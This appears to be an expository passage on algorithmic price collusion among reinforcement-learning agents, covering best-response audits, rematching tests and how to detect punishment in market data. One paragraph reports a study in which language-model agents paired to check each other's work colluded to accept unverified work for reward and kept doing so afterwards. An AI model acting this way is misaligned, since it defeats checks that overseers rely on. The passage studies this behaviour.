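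Freezing the rival's policy makes the problem stationary, so a researcher can solve it exactly. Let $r(s)$ be the price that the frozen rival charges in state $s$. If the agent charges $p$, it earns $\pi(p, r(s))$ this period, and the next state is the pair of prices $(p, r(s))$. The most it can earn from state $s$ onwards, in discounted profit, is

$$V(s)=\max_{p}\Big[\pi\big(p,r(s)\big)+\delta\,V\big(p,r(s)\big)\Big].$$

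There is one such equation for each of the 225 states. (Den Boer and colleagues solve a version with an extra term for a rival that still prices at random some of the time.) Dynamic programming is the general name for methods that solve equations like these, and one standard method works as follows:

1. Start with the agent's own frozen rule and calculate what it is worth in every state. This takes 225 linear equations, because the rule fixes the agent's price and the $\max$ disappears.
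2. In each state, work out what the agent would earn by charging each of the fifteen prices once and then going back to the rule.
3. Wherever some price does better than the rule's own price, change the rule to the best one.
4. Repeat with the revised rule until no state offers an improvement.

Each round compares only 3,375 combinations of state and price, and the final rule is an exact best response. The best-response gain is the value of this final rule at the agent's usual prices, relative to the value of the original rule at the same prices.

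### Half of sessions, or one pair in a thousand

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues checked whether their frozen policies were in equilibrium. In their main case, both agents played a best response at the prices they visited in 50.5 percent of sessions. The average loss from falling short of a best response, which they call the Q-loss, was only 0.2 percent of profit, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. They found that the loss often arose because an agent had settled on the permitted price just above or just below the ideal one. They concluded that trained agents offer "very little scope" for exploitation, however smart the opponent.

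Lopes de Moraes and De Losso applied dynamic programming to their 1,024 trained pairs and found a great deal of scope.

| | 2020 equilibrium check | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Pairs with both agents at a best response | 50.5% | 0.1% (one pair) |
| Average shortfall from a best response | 0.2% | 17.5% |

In the audit, only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response, and the median gain from switching to one was 16.2 percent. Yet the standard one-period undercut lost money in 92 percent of the same pairs. For a pair at a steady price of 1.775, a gain of 17.5 percent is worth about 1.13 in discounted profit, while the one-period undercut lost 0.173 on average.

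Training length explains at most part of the gap. In the five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained until their strategies stopped changing, as the 2020 study did, the average gain was 10.4 percent, about fifty times the size of the loss reported in 2020. Five pairs are too few to tell how much difference the extra training makes, since gains for individual agents in the main group ranged from zero to 93.7 percent.

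### Changing one price and changing a plan

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the two calculations measured different things. As they read it, the 2020 procedure changes one price, then lets the agent resume its own rule, and covers only states the pair visits in normal play. Their own calculation lets the agent choose again in every later period.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. An agent earns 10 per period at its usual prices, and its discount factor is 0.95. One odd move would earn it 9 and put the rival in an unfamiliar state. If the agent then followed its own rule, it would return to its usual prices and earn 10 again. But the rival's frozen table contains a mistake in this state, and an agent that exploited it could earn 13 in every period from then on.

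| Plan | Calculation | Discounted profit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the usual prices | 10 / 0.05 | 200 |
| Odd move, then resume the old rule | 9 + 0.95 × 200 | 199 |
| Odd move, then exploit the rival's reaction | 9 + 0.95 × 13 / 0.05 | 256 |

Changing one price at the usual state reduces the agent's earnings from 200 to 199, which suggests that the agent is playing a best response, but the best plan earns 28 percent more.

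Checking single changes is enough when profits are discounted and the rival's rule is fixed. Under these conditions, the one-shot deviation principle states that a rule is optimal from every state if and only if changing one price and then resuming the rule would not pay in any state. Suppose no single change pays, but some longer plan beats the rule. Discounting makes the distant future negligible, so a version of the plan with only finitely many changes would also beat the rule. The agent returns to its rule after the last of these changes, so that change is a single deviation and can be dropped without loss. The same argument then applies to the change before it, and so on back to the first. Dropping them all leaves the original rule, so the longer plan could not have been better.

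The argument holds only if the check covers every state, because the last change may happen in a state that the agents never visit in normal play. A pair with constant prices visits only one of the 225 states. In the example, the problem appears only in the state after the odd move, where exploiting the rival once and then resuming the old rule earns 13 + 0.95 × 200, or 203, compared with 200 for the old rule. The gain is only 1.5 percent, but the agent can repeat it every period, which raises the total gain to 28 percent.

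The total gain from any plan is the discounted sum of such one-step gains along its route:

$$V^{\text{plan}}(s_0)-V^{\text{rule}}(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^{t}g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is what the agent would gain or lose by making the plan's move in period $t$ and then resuming its rule. In the example, the odd move contributes −1 and every later period contributes 3, which gives −1 + 19 × 3 = 56.

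The 2020 figures for unvisited states are large enough to fill the gap in the same way. The loss in the main case averaged 1.8 percent over all 225 states, and Calvano and colleagues say that the agents very rarely play a subgame perfect equilibrium. According to their online appendix, both agents play a best response in only about 5 to 30 percent of states, depending on the learning rate and exploration decay. If the 1.8 percent is an average of one-step losses, it is more than such a plan would require: after an opening move that lost 3 percent, the plan would need to gain about 1.1 percent in each later period to reach 17.5 percent overall.

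### Which calculation did the 2020 paper make?

The paper's descriptions of the check support different readings. According to the main text, fixing the rival's strategy produces "a system of linear equations" for the true table of values. But the equation for a best response contains a maximum over the agent's next prices, so it is not linear. The equations are linear only if the agent's later prices are also fixed, as in step 1 of the method above. This supports the audit's reading that the 2020 check is the first round of that method, applied to the visited states.

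The online appendix instead describes the loss as the gap between an agent's actual payoff and "the maximum theoretical payoff" from a best response to the rival's strategy. Taken literally, that maximum is over every possible plan, including permanent departures from the usual prices. The two papers would then contradict each other.

The numbers make the audit's reading more likely. If the 2020 check had covered every plan, about half of all pairs trained to the same stopping rule should offer no gain from deviating, and the average gain should be near 0.2 percent. An average of 10.4 percent in five such pairs would then be very unlikely, unless the two sets of agents differ in some unidentified way or one of the calculations is wrong.

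We can't settle this from the wording alone, but we can test it with the published code. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) have published the data and code for their article, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have published their code and trained tables. Running the 2020 check on the audit's tables would show whether it returns a loss near 0.2 percent for agents that could gain 17.5 percent.

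In the appendix, Calvano and colleagues also forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, trying every lower price. Nearly every combination of usual price and cut lost money in more than 90 percent of cases, typically 2 to 4 percent of discounted profit. But the deviating agent always went back to its old rule afterwards, as it did after the five-period cut to the Nash price, so these tests don't show whether a cleverer deviation would pay.

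Even a loss of zero would not show that agents punish each other. Den Boer and colleagues note that a small loss implies at most that a pair of agents is close to some equilibrium, which need not be collusive. For example, two agents that charge the Nash price in every state also have zero loss.

### Where the extra profit comes from

A gain of 17.5 percent is more than a firm could usually make against a rival that never reacted. If both agents charge 1.775, the average price in the audit, the best undercut raises a firm's profit from 0.322 to 0.353, or just under 10 percent. Repeating that undercut forever against a passive rival would produce the same gain. To earn 17.5 percent more, the firm has to get its rival to charge more than 1.775 at least some of the time.

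A frozen table with scattered entries makes that possible. In every period the deviating agent can choose among fifteen next states, so it can steer towards those where the rival's table happens to contain a high price. The best plan therefore works partly by avoiding punishment and partly by finding mistakes in the table that have nothing to do with punishment.

Some of the average also comes from unequal pairs, in which one agent earns much less than the other and has more to gain from deviating. The extreme case, an agent that could raise its profit by 93.7 percent, must come from such a pair. According to den Boer and colleagues' figures for this market, no pair of prices on the list earns a firm more than 0.427 in a period, so this agent was earning at most 0.220, slightly less than it would at the Nash price.

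This limits what the best-response gain can show about deterrence. A pair might punish every ordinary undercut effectively and still show a large gain because of a few bad entries in a remote part of one table. The gain proves that the pair is not in equilibrium, but it does not separate weak punishment from poor play elsewhere. It would help to know how the gain grows as the deviation is allowed to last two, three, then five periods. The punishments would be weak by any standard if a simple two-period undercut were profitable in most pairs, but strong against most of what a rival is likely to try if profit required a route through eight unusual states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report the two ends of this range, a single forced period and an unlimited plan.

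### Small gains among Frick's agents

Frick's neural-network agents look far harder to exploit. After 50,000 periods, the median measured gain from deviating was 0.003 percent, and the middle half of the gains lay between −0.002 and 0.017 percent. The mean was higher, at 0.06 percent, because a few agents could gain much more.

These percentages are on a different scale from the audit's. Frick averages over 100 periods, which divides a one-period gain by 100 but leaves a gain of 17.5 percent in every period at 17.5 percent. Most of the difference between the two papers' figures could therefore come from how long the deviation lasts. With a discount factor of 0.95, Frick puts the gain at no more than about 1 percent in the common case where deviating pays, but a single period makes up only a twentieth of discounted profit.

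Frick tested one-period deviations and only one longer kind, in which the agent held the same low price for five periods. Of the deviations that were unprofitable for one period, 83 percent were also unprofitable for five, and the rest gained only hundredths of a percent. Since 36 percent of all deviations tested were unprofitable for one period, about 30 percent were unprofitable at both lengths.

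None of these tests lets the deviating agent adapt its price to the rival's response, and Frick did not compute an optimal plan. In a phase diagram of one representative pair, prices fall to near the Nash level and stay there after a large one-period deviation, but gradually return to high levels after a small one. This suggests that a firm facing such a rival might do well by making small cuts for as long as the rival keeps returning to high prices. The five-period test doesn't check this strategy because it repeats only the larger cut.

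A search over lasting plans would also fit these agents better, because they learn to maximise long-run average profit. A one-off gain of any size leaves that average unchanged, so a plan can raise it only by bringing in more profit over the long run, as the move from 10 to 13 per period does in the invented example.

Frick's agents have no list of 225 states, but a researcher could approximate the problem with a fine grid of prices. A grid of 100 prices would give 10,000 states and a million combinations of state and price, which is manageable. Nobody has yet measured the gains from deviating, but they might well be smaller than in the audit, because a neural network responds similarly to similar prices and so has fewer isolated mistakes to exploit than a table.

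### Would a rival ever find the best plan?

No pricing program in these experiments solves the dynamic programming problem, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that their test is demanding. They use it to measure how far the agents are from equilibrium, not to suggest that the agents should have been perfect.

Late in training, an agent is very unlikely to find such a plan by chance. With the exploration decay of the main 2020 case, the chance of trying one particular price at random is about 0.12 percent per period after a million periods. At that rate, an agent would try two particular prices in a row about once in 670,000 periods, and three in a row about once in 550 million. One success would also not be enough, because an update with a learning rate of 0.15 moves an estimate only 15 percent of the way toward its new target.

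A late-training agent does experience one kind of deviation, a single random price followed by its usual rule. The forced-deviation test reproduces exactly this. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call it the deviation "no optimizer would choose", but Q-learners do make it, and it usually loses money. The rival's reaction can therefore help to explain why an agent that tries a price cut returns to its old price. They accept that retaliation may stabilise prices in this way against naive deviations. Their stronger claim, that high prices survive because "deviation is never tried", holds only for the profitable plans, since agents do try simple cuts.

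The best plan matters more if a competent firm is involved. By Calvano and colleagues' own argument about programs that fail to optimise, a firm might well discard one that leaves 10 to 17 percent of extra profit uncollected. The firm could find a better plan without seeing its rival's table, by retraining its own program while the rival's stayed fixed. But it could count on the whole gain only while the rival's program remained fixed. If that program kept learning, its lower profits would lead it to start changing the entries that the plan exploits.

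Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the trained pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player does the best it can given its beliefs about the other, and those beliefs are correct along the path the players actually follow. Beliefs about what would happen off that path may be wrong because neither player tests them. For a Q-learner, the table entries serve as its beliefs. The entry for the usual price is accurate because the agent updates it constantly, but an entry for an unusual price in an unusual state may date from when the rival was still pricing at random.

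Self-confirming equilibrium describes the audit's results well, though it is offered as an interpretation, not a theorem. It does not settle whether the agents learned to punish. Two agents playing win-stay lose-shift qualify, because every Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming, and their punishments work. Two agents that always charge the monopoly price and never punish also qualify if each has a table that wrongly undervalues every price cut. The two cases differ in whether the low estimates for price cuts are correct. Such estimates would be correct in most of the audited pairs for a single cut followed by the agent's own rule, but not for the longer plans.

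## Pairing trained agents with new opponents

Nearly all the tests so far keep trained partners together, so they cannot show whether an agent has a punishment rule it would use against any rival or whether the pattern exists only between agents that learned together. To find out, researchers pair each agent with one from a different training run.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare this with economics experiments in which some participants keep the same partner throughout and others play with strangers. Changing partners should disrupt cooperation that depends on an understanding between two particular people, but not cooperation that comes from a person's own habit.

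Researchers can let the agents keep learning after pairing them with new opponents, which shows how quickly a new pair returns to high prices. They can also freeze the agents' policies before the change to see what each agent learned with its old opponent.

### New partners that keep learning

Calvano and colleagues paired their trained agents with new opponents to see whether firms could train pricing programs in a simulator and then use them against real competitors. A chess program can use nearly everything it learned by playing against itself when it faces a new opponent, but pricing programs have to coordinate, and each pair may have learned to do so in its own way.

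They left learning on and switched exploration off. The average profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, not far above the 0.12 that the price list alone can produce, and they concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific". Profits then rose again, and the new pairs settled at a somewhat lower profit gain than the original in less than a tenth of the original training time. Switching exploration back on restored the original level. The recovery still took tens of thousands of periods, and at one price change an hour, 40,000 periods is about four and a half years.

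The quick recovery has a simpler explanation than the agents keeping some general knowledge of how to punish. The entries in an agent's table still reflect what it earned with its old partner, so lower profits lead it to try other prices. Optimistic initialisation has much the same effect, and it produced high prices even among agents with no memory. The recovery is therefore weak evidence that the new pairs had learned to punish.

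### New partners with frozen policies

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) ran the test with learning off, in a version of the standard market with 20 prices and several cost levels. When agents played their original partners, the average profit gain was 0.70 to 0.87, depending on cost, and after a forced price cut, prices fell and gradually recovered. They then paired agents from training runs that differed only in their random numbers. On average, profits dropped to the Nash level and stayed there however long the agents played.

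Playing longer could hardly have helped, because with 20 prices, two agents with frozen policies start repeating the same sequence of prices within 400 periods. When the agents could update their tables again, profits slowly returned to a fairly high level.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen test on their audited agents, with the usual fifteen prices. They made 2,000 random matchings and averaged the long-run price in each over all 225 starting states. The average price index fell from 0.669 within the original pairs to 0.134, and 7.4 percent of the matchings had average prices below the Nash price. The index fell almost as far, to 0.138, when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

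An index of 0.134 corresponds to a price of about 1.53, much lower than the 1.70 that random choice would give. The agents must therefore charge systematically low prices in unfamiliar situations. Some of these low prices may be left over from early training, though the best price at that stage was about 1.58, an index of 0.24. Prices would also stay low if each agent punished any departure from its original pair's path, because each would treat the other's unfamiliar prices as departures.

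### What the drop in profits measures

If agents fail with strangers because they have adapted too closely to one partner, training with several partners should help. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested this with agents that set prices using a small Q-table. Some agents kept one partner throughout training, while others changed partners at random within a group of four. In half of the runs, the agents could not see their rival's prices.

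Averaged over training, the profit gain was 0.27 higher for agents that kept one partner than for those that changed partners. The difference was about as large when agents could not see their rivals' prices and so could not respond to a price cut. Two agents can therefore adjust to each other in a way that raises prices without either punishing the other.

Arslan and colleagues then froze the agents that had kept one partner and matched them with others from the same run. The average profit gain fell by 0.33 when agents could see their rival's prices, but by only 0.02 when they could not.

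Plain Q-learners also played against true strangers from another run. Agents that had trained with one partner lost 0.28, and agents that had changed partners lost 0.18, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Meeting a stranger evidently lowers profits even for agents that trained with several partners, so a drop in profits after rematching cannot be due entirely to adaptation to one partner.

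### High prices that survive a change of partner

In another experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues, each agent could observe only its own last price. These agents settled on high prices in some markets, mainly those with higher costs, and the outcome was almost the same when they were paired with new rivals.

This robustness follows from the design, because a frozen agent that sees only its own last price charges the same sequence of prices whoever it faces. It cannot punish a rival, although the prices it charges after a cut of its own can make that cut unprofitable, as they did for Courthoud's agents. The same reasoning explains why Arslan and colleagues' agents lost almost nothing with new partners when rivals' prices were hidden.

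High prices that survive rematching are therefore not evidence of punishment. Eschenbaum and colleagues draw a different lesson for competition policy. They suggest that rival firms could agree on how to design their programs, such as what the programs observe, and then train them separately. The resulting high prices would not depend on the programs having met before.

### Why two punishment rules can clash

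Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown among agents that do see their rival's price to overfitting, meaning that each agent adapts to details of its one training partner's behavior that do not recur with other opponents. In their example, two pairs settled on the same high price but followed quite different paths after a forced price cut. One pair returned to the high price from every starting point, while the other sometimes ended elsewhere. When Eschenbaum and colleagues matched an agent from the first pair with one from the second, several outcomes were possible, but none was the shared high price.

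In an invented example, the agents in pairs A and B usually charge 1.78. After one agent cuts its price, both agents in pair A charge 1.54, then 1.62, then 1.70, and then return to 1.78. In pair B, both agents charge 1.43 for one period and then return to 1.78. Either response makes a one-period cut to 1.62 unprofitable.

Now match an agent from A with an agent from B, starting at 1.78, and force the agent from B to cut its price to 1.62:

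1. In the next period, the agent from A charges 1.54 and the agent from B charges 1.43, as each would have done in its old pair.
2. The last prices are now 1.54 and 1.43. Neither old pair passed through this state on its way back, so neither agent has had much practice in it.
3. From here the two may end up at almost any price, and nothing leads them back to 1.78.

The punishment carries over to the new pair because a frozen agent's reply depends only on the last two prices. It responds to a new opponent's first price cut exactly as it would to the same cut from its training partner. In the example, the agent that cut its price gains 0.031 and then loses about 0.07 in the next period alone. However, the new pair has no shared way to return to high prices.

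The new pair would also keep charging 1.78 if it started there and nobody disturbed it, because each agent charges 1.78 whenever both just did. The index of 0.138 for agents whose original pairs charged the same price must therefore come mostly from other starting states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accordingly say that the new pairs lack the structure that would return prices to the shared level.

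### Does a real threat have to work on strangers?

A strategy can be a punishment strategy without producing high prices with every opponent. Eschenbaum and colleagues note that many different strategies can support high prices in a repeated game, so two players can each have such a strategy and still fail to coordinate.

The outcome of a pairing can be calculated exactly in the two-price market. Suppose one firm plays win-stay lose-shift and the other plays grim trigger, with a discount factor of 0.95. The table follows the audit in averaging the long-run price index over all possible starting states.

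| Strategies | Starting states that lead to high prices | Average price index | Does undercutting from the high price pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both win-stay lose-shift | 4 of 4 | 1 | No |
| Both grim trigger | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | No |
| One of each | 1 of 4 | 0.44 | No |

If the mixed pair starts with both prices high, neither firm can gain by undercutting. From any other start, the grim-trigger firm prices low forever and the other firm alternates between high and low. Two grim-trigger firms have an even lower average over all starting states, although grim trigger is the textbook punishment strategy. A low average therefore shows that a pair cannot reach high prices, not that the firms would fail to sustain high prices already in place.

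The frozen tests rule out a general rule of charging a high price against any rival that does the same and lowering it only when undercut. If each agent had learned that rule, new pairs would reach high prices from many starting states. They seldom do, so the agents learned something much more specific. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso go further and call the high prices a convention of the pair, not a strategy that either agent has. A convention can still include a threat. To test for one, researchers could start rematched agents at a price they share, force one agent to cut its price, and record the other's reply and the lost profit.

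The audit forced price changes in rematched pairs only after prices had settled. By then, the agents no longer had a high price to defend. Prices were scattered between the bottom of the price list and a wide band above it, and the forced change could not be distinguished from the other price movements.

### Opponents that follow a script

A scripted opponent follows a known rule, so a researcher knows which replies would increase the trained agent's reward. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether trained agents would cooperate with a grim-trigger player.

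Whether this test is informative depends on the starting state. If the previous prices are chosen at random, the grim-trigger player will usually treat the agent's price as an undercut and switch to the Nash price at once. It then charges the Nash price whatever the agent does, so the agent has no cooperation to maintain or break. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore started both players at the cooperative price and let them play for 50 periods.

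Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 (77 percent) undercut the grim-trigger player within four periods, which set off permanent Nash pricing. Among the agents trained until their strategies stopped changing, four of five did the same.

Against nine scripted opponents, the agents' average price index was 0.155. It ranged from 0.12 against a rival that always charged the Nash price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. The most profitable reply to a constant monopoly price is a price of about 1.66, an index of 0.41, so on average the agents priced too low to maximize profit even against a rival that never responded.

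Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. This is true in that a frozen agent with one period of memory cannot work out what a new opponent will do later. The test's implications for punishment are less clear. An agent that usually charges 1.78 may have little experience of the scripted grim-trigger player's cooperative price. If the agent has learned to charge low prices whenever play leaves its usual path, it will do so here, and the scripted player will treat that as an undercut. Cooperation would then break down because both players follow punishment rules. Setting the scripted player's cooperative price to each agent's usual price would remove this problem.

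### Policies that can deter a skilled rival

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, found that some Q-learners keep a form of deterrence when paired with new opponents. They judged each trained policy by how well it performs with its original partner and against a rival that plays the best response to it.

Both measures start from the discounted profit that policy $\pi$ earns against policy $\rho$, averaged over all starting states:

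$$\bar V^{\pi|\rho}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}V^{\pi|\rho}(s).$$

Paired cooperativeness consists of this average for each of two policies playing together, here a policy and its training partner. Cooperative robustness consists of the averages for the policy and for its best-responding rival. (If the rival has several equally good responses, Luo and colleagues use the one that is worst for the policy.) The two measures lead to three types:

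| Type | With its training partner | Against a best-responding rival |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Both earn little | Both earn little |
| Naively collusive | Both earn a lot | The rival earns much more |
| Robustly collusive | Both earn a lot | Both still earn a lot |

A robustly collusive policy makes high prices the best choice even for a rival that can plan any deviation. In the two-price market, win-stay lose-shift is robustly collusive because even repeated undercutting earns a rival less than cooperating.

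With four prices, the trained policies form three distinct clusters that match these types. Luo and colleagues defined the types by rank when they used fifteen prices. Robustly collusive policies are in the top third both with their partner and against a best response. Naively collusive policies are in the top third with their partner but the bottom third against a best response, and competitive policies are in the bottom third with their partner and the middle third against a best response. Because these cutoffs are relative, no type can contain more than a third of the policies, a "robust" policy is only more robust than most, and the size of each group doesn't show how often training produces real deterrence. The four-price clusters are better evidence that the types are real, though they come from a much simpler market.

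This finding is compatible with the audit's average best-response gain of 17.5 percent, because that average includes easily exploited agents and measures the rival's gain, not what the exploited agent still earns. Luo and colleagues also found no credible threats among their trained pairs, meaning threats that an agent would find it optimal to carry out. But a frozen policy carries out its threats even when doing so isn't optimal, so they can still deter a rival that knows the policy.

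A policy that deters a skilled rival may still fail to cooperate with another trained agent. In a game with fifteen possible prices, Luo and colleagues paired robustly collusive agents from different runs and let them learn slowly, at a rate of 0.005. Over 10,000 periods, the agents earned about 0.24 per period, close to the competitive profit of 0.22 and far below the monopoly profit of 0.34. Competitive agents with the same learning rate earned slightly more with each other, about 0.26. This is the most direct evidence that poor results with a new opponent do not disprove deterrence, because the agents with the strongest deterrents were no better at coordinating with new opponents.

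Faster learning helped. Luo and colleagues treated the choice of policy type and learning rate as a game between two firms. In one equilibrium, both firms choose naively collusive policies with a learning rate of 0.5 and reach a profit gain of about 0.70. In another, they mix naive and robust policies and reach about 0.50. The firms had 10,000 periods, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

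High prices were less common when firms had only 3,000 periods, and they did not persist when one firm had lower costs. They also became less common when Luo and colleagues lowered the values in the agents' tables without changing the agents' initial prices. This fits the explanation above for the 2020 recovery, that high table values lead rematched agents to keep trying other prices.

People are also new opponents for a trained program. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants in a repeated pricing game could hand their decisions to an algorithm that sustains high prices when it plays against itself. With human users in the market, the algorithm reinforced competition, and participants used it less over time.

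### Language-model agents keep the habit

Language models behave differently when their partner changes. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that check each other's work. Under the rules, an agent could accept work only after reading its complete log, but the logs were too long to send, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. The reward, however, favoured accepting. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding when both agents accepted anyway. Once this had happened twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and replaced one agent with a fresh copy of the same model.

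After the reward stopped, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73, 99 or 56 percent of its verdicts, depending on which of three models it used, while the newcomer never did. While the reward continued, the remaining agent often formed a new collusion with the newcomer, and in two of the three models this happened faster than between two fresh agents. Erasing both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended the collusion completely.

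Cahyono contrasts these agents with Q-learners, whose policies are fitted to one partner. The language models had come to treat a summary as sufficient evidence, and they could do so with anyone's work. Neither agent had to threaten the other, so the habit survived without punishment. Cahyono also tried a market with two competing sellers, but fresh agents there did not reliably price competitively, so Cahyono could not tell a persistent habit from the model's ordinary behaviour.

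## Telling punishment from ordinary adaptation in market data

An investigator of a real market has a record of prices, perhaps with sales and less often with costs, but cannot freeze the firms' pricing programs, force one of them to cut its price, or pair it with a program it has not faced before. In such records, one firm often cuts its price and another follows, and most of these episodes have ordinary explanations.

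A firm adapts in the ordinary way when it changes its price because the new price earns more under present conditions, apart from any effect on its rival's later behaviour. It may be responding to a change in cost or demand, or trying to keep customers who would otherwise leave for a cheaper rival. A learning program may also be relearning, which means trying other prices after the market shifts until its estimates fit again.

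### Three explanations for one pair of price cuts

Suppose two firms in the standard logit market both charge 1.78. One cuts its price to 1.62, and in the next period the other cuts to 1.54.

The follower may be punishing the firm that cut first. In the earlier example of a learned punishment, both firms charged 1.54 after a cut to 1.62 and then raised their prices back to 1.78.

But the follower may simply be choosing the most profitable price for a single period. If each unit costs 1 and the follower expects its rival to stay at 1.62, its most profitable price under the logit condition $p-c=\mu/(1-q)$ is again about 1.54. At that price it sells to 53 percent of customers and earns 0.286, compared with 0.236 if it had stayed at 1.78.

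Costs may instead have fallen for both firms. If each unit used to cost 1.35, then 1.78 was the Nash price and the firms were competing normally. If the cost then fell to 1 and one firm's software reacted first, that firm's best reply to 1.78 on the standard list of fifteen prices would be 1.62, and the other firm's best reply to 1.62 would be 1.54.

| | Punishment | One-period best response | Shared cost fall |
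|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit, before and after | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.35, 1 |
| Reply to the cut to 1.62 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Later prices | Climb back to 1.78 | Fall to about 1.47 and stay | Fall to about 1.47 and stay |
| Was 1.78 a best reply to 1.78 at the start? | No | No | Yes |

The response to the price cut is the same in all three cases, so the investigator needs other evidence, such as how long prices stay low. If costs and demand have not changed, a firm that always chooses its best price for the current period has no reason to return to 1.78. But a temporary fall in costs would also make prices fall and then recover, so a recovery is weak evidence of punishment until the investigator knows what happened to costs.

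An analyst who knows the firms' costs can also tell whether the starting price needs explaining. At a cost of 1, each firm could have earned 10 percent more for one period by cutting its own price from 1.78 to about 1.60. Firms that stayed at 1.78 were therefore not choosing one-period best responses, though they may have failed to discover the more profitable price.

The size of the reply can sometimes help distinguish punishment from ordinary adaptation. If only the rival's cost had fallen from 1.35, the other firm's best reply to 1.62 would be about 1.73, so a drop to 1.54 would be far too large for a best reply. A drop to 1.43 would be suspicious even at a cost of 1, because the firm would give up about 4 percent of what it could earn that period against a rival at 1.62.

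However, a test that requires a price below the best response would miss many punishments. Under permanent reversion to the Nash price, for example, each firm's low price is its best response to the other's. The test would also miss Calvano and colleagues' trained agents. After a rival's forced cut, their average price was about 1.54, slightly above the price that would have been most profitable, about 1.51.

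Relearning is harder to tell from punishment in a single episode, because prices can also fall and recover while a program revises its estimates. Repeated episodes help because a program with a settled punishment rule responds the same way whenever the same situation recurs, while one that is still relearning should change its responses.

### Retraining one firm's program

Courthoud proposes a test that needs no model of demand. The reasoning is that an algorithm able to learn a collusive strategy should also be able to learn to exploit one. In simulation, the test works as follows:

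1. Train two Q-learners together until their strategies stop changing.
2. Fix one agent's strategy.
3. Reset the other agent's exploration rate to its starting level, so that it again chooses at random, and let it learn against the fixed rival.
4. Compare its profit before and after.

The retrained agent found a more profitable strategy both when the agents could see only their own past prices and when they could see each other's. When the fixed rival always charged the Nash price, the retrained agent kept its competitive strategy and gained nothing.

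No authority could easily run this test on a market. Retraining costs a firm money while its program experiments, and every other program would have to stop learning in the meantime. Courthoud therefore tried a version that uses only one firm's records:

1. For each combination of situation and price, find the most recent period in which the firm was in that situation and charged that price.
2. Note the profit it earned and the situation that followed.
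3. Treat these observations as a description of the market, and calculate the best strategy for it.
4. Run that strategy against the actual rival and see whether prices and profits change.

The evidence about prices the firm doesn't usually charge comes from its own random exploration. For agents that saw only their own past prices, the recalculated strategy was more competitive and seemed to earn more, though the results were noisy. For agents that also saw their rival's prices, it was clearly more competitive but did not earn significantly more. Courthoud suggests that the recalculation overfit the data. When the rival always charged the Nash price, recalculation again produced no better strategy.

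The version of the test that uses records is therefore weakest in the standard case, where agents can see and punish each other's price cuts. The test relies on the idea that colluding agents can be exploited, and a strategy that charges less without earning more does not show that they can be.

The test also assumes that the recorded observations still describe how the rival behaves. A program that has nearly stopped exploring has few recent observations of unusual prices, and the older ones may date from when its rival played differently. Courthoud notes that including more periods reduces noise but brings in more outdated behaviour. An outside investigator would also need to know which past prices the program uses and how it values future profit.

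Even with perfect data, the test detects exploitable behaviour, which is not the same as punishment. Agents that could not see their rival's prices failed the test, though neither could respond to the other. Two firms playing win-stay lose-shift in the two-price market would pass while both charged the monopoly price, because their strategies are already in equilibrium. Courthoud's argument depends on collusive strategies not being subgame perfect. That is true of most trained pairs so far, but the test would therefore miss the most effective punishments.

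The competitive control was also an easy case for the test, because a rival that charges one constant price has no odd responses to exploit. A trained agent that usually charges the Nash price but has a few badly chosen prices elsewhere in its table might be exploitable, and would then fail the test without having colluded.

### Price wars that nobody provoked

In the standard pricing experiments, agents see what their rivals charged, but many firms see only their own results. For these firms, a bad month can mean either that a rival has cheated or that demand has fallen.

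Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed how a cartel could police itself when its members cannot tell cheating from weak demand. Firms choose how much to produce and observe the market price but not each other's output. When the price falls below a threshold, they all raise output for a time, which starts a price war. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows weak demand. The price wars are still necessary because without them a firm could overproduce and blame the low price on demand.

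Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, gave Q-learners a version of this market. The price is

$$p = d-q_1-q_2,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two firms' outputs and $d$ is 290 or 310 with equal probability, independently each period. Production costs nothing. Each firm produces 100 in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 75 under full collusion, with average profits of 10,000 and 11,250. The agents choose among fifteen outputs between 70 and 105 and remember only the previous price.

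If both firms produce 75, the price is 160 when demand is high and 140 when it is low. A firm that sees a price of 140 cannot tell whether demand was low or its rival produced 95 when demand was high. The firm could reasonably suspect its rival, because producing 95 would raise the rival's average profit to 12,350.

The agents learned to produce less than the Nash output and earned substantial supracompetitive profits, though smaller than under full collusion. When the price fell low enough, they began a price war that was harshest at first and then faded. Both deviations and adverse demand shocks set off these wars. Profits declined as prices became less informative about the rival's output.

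Calzolari and colleagues note that the agents' behavior closely resembles Green and Porter's strategies. The agents may nevertheless start price wars more often than deterrence requires. Two firms that each produced 75 could safely ignore a price of 140 and punish only a price of 120, which would never occur while both kept to 75 but would occur half of the time if one produced 95. This comparison is loose because the agents did not reach full collusion. But their price wars after harmless shocks resemble those in the standard market, where agents started them after a rival raised its price.

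To an investigator, an unprovoked price war looks much like ordinary adaptation to weak demand. There may be no firm that deviated first, so searching the record for one may be futile. Occasional price wars may also sustain collusion, so they do not prove that it has failed.

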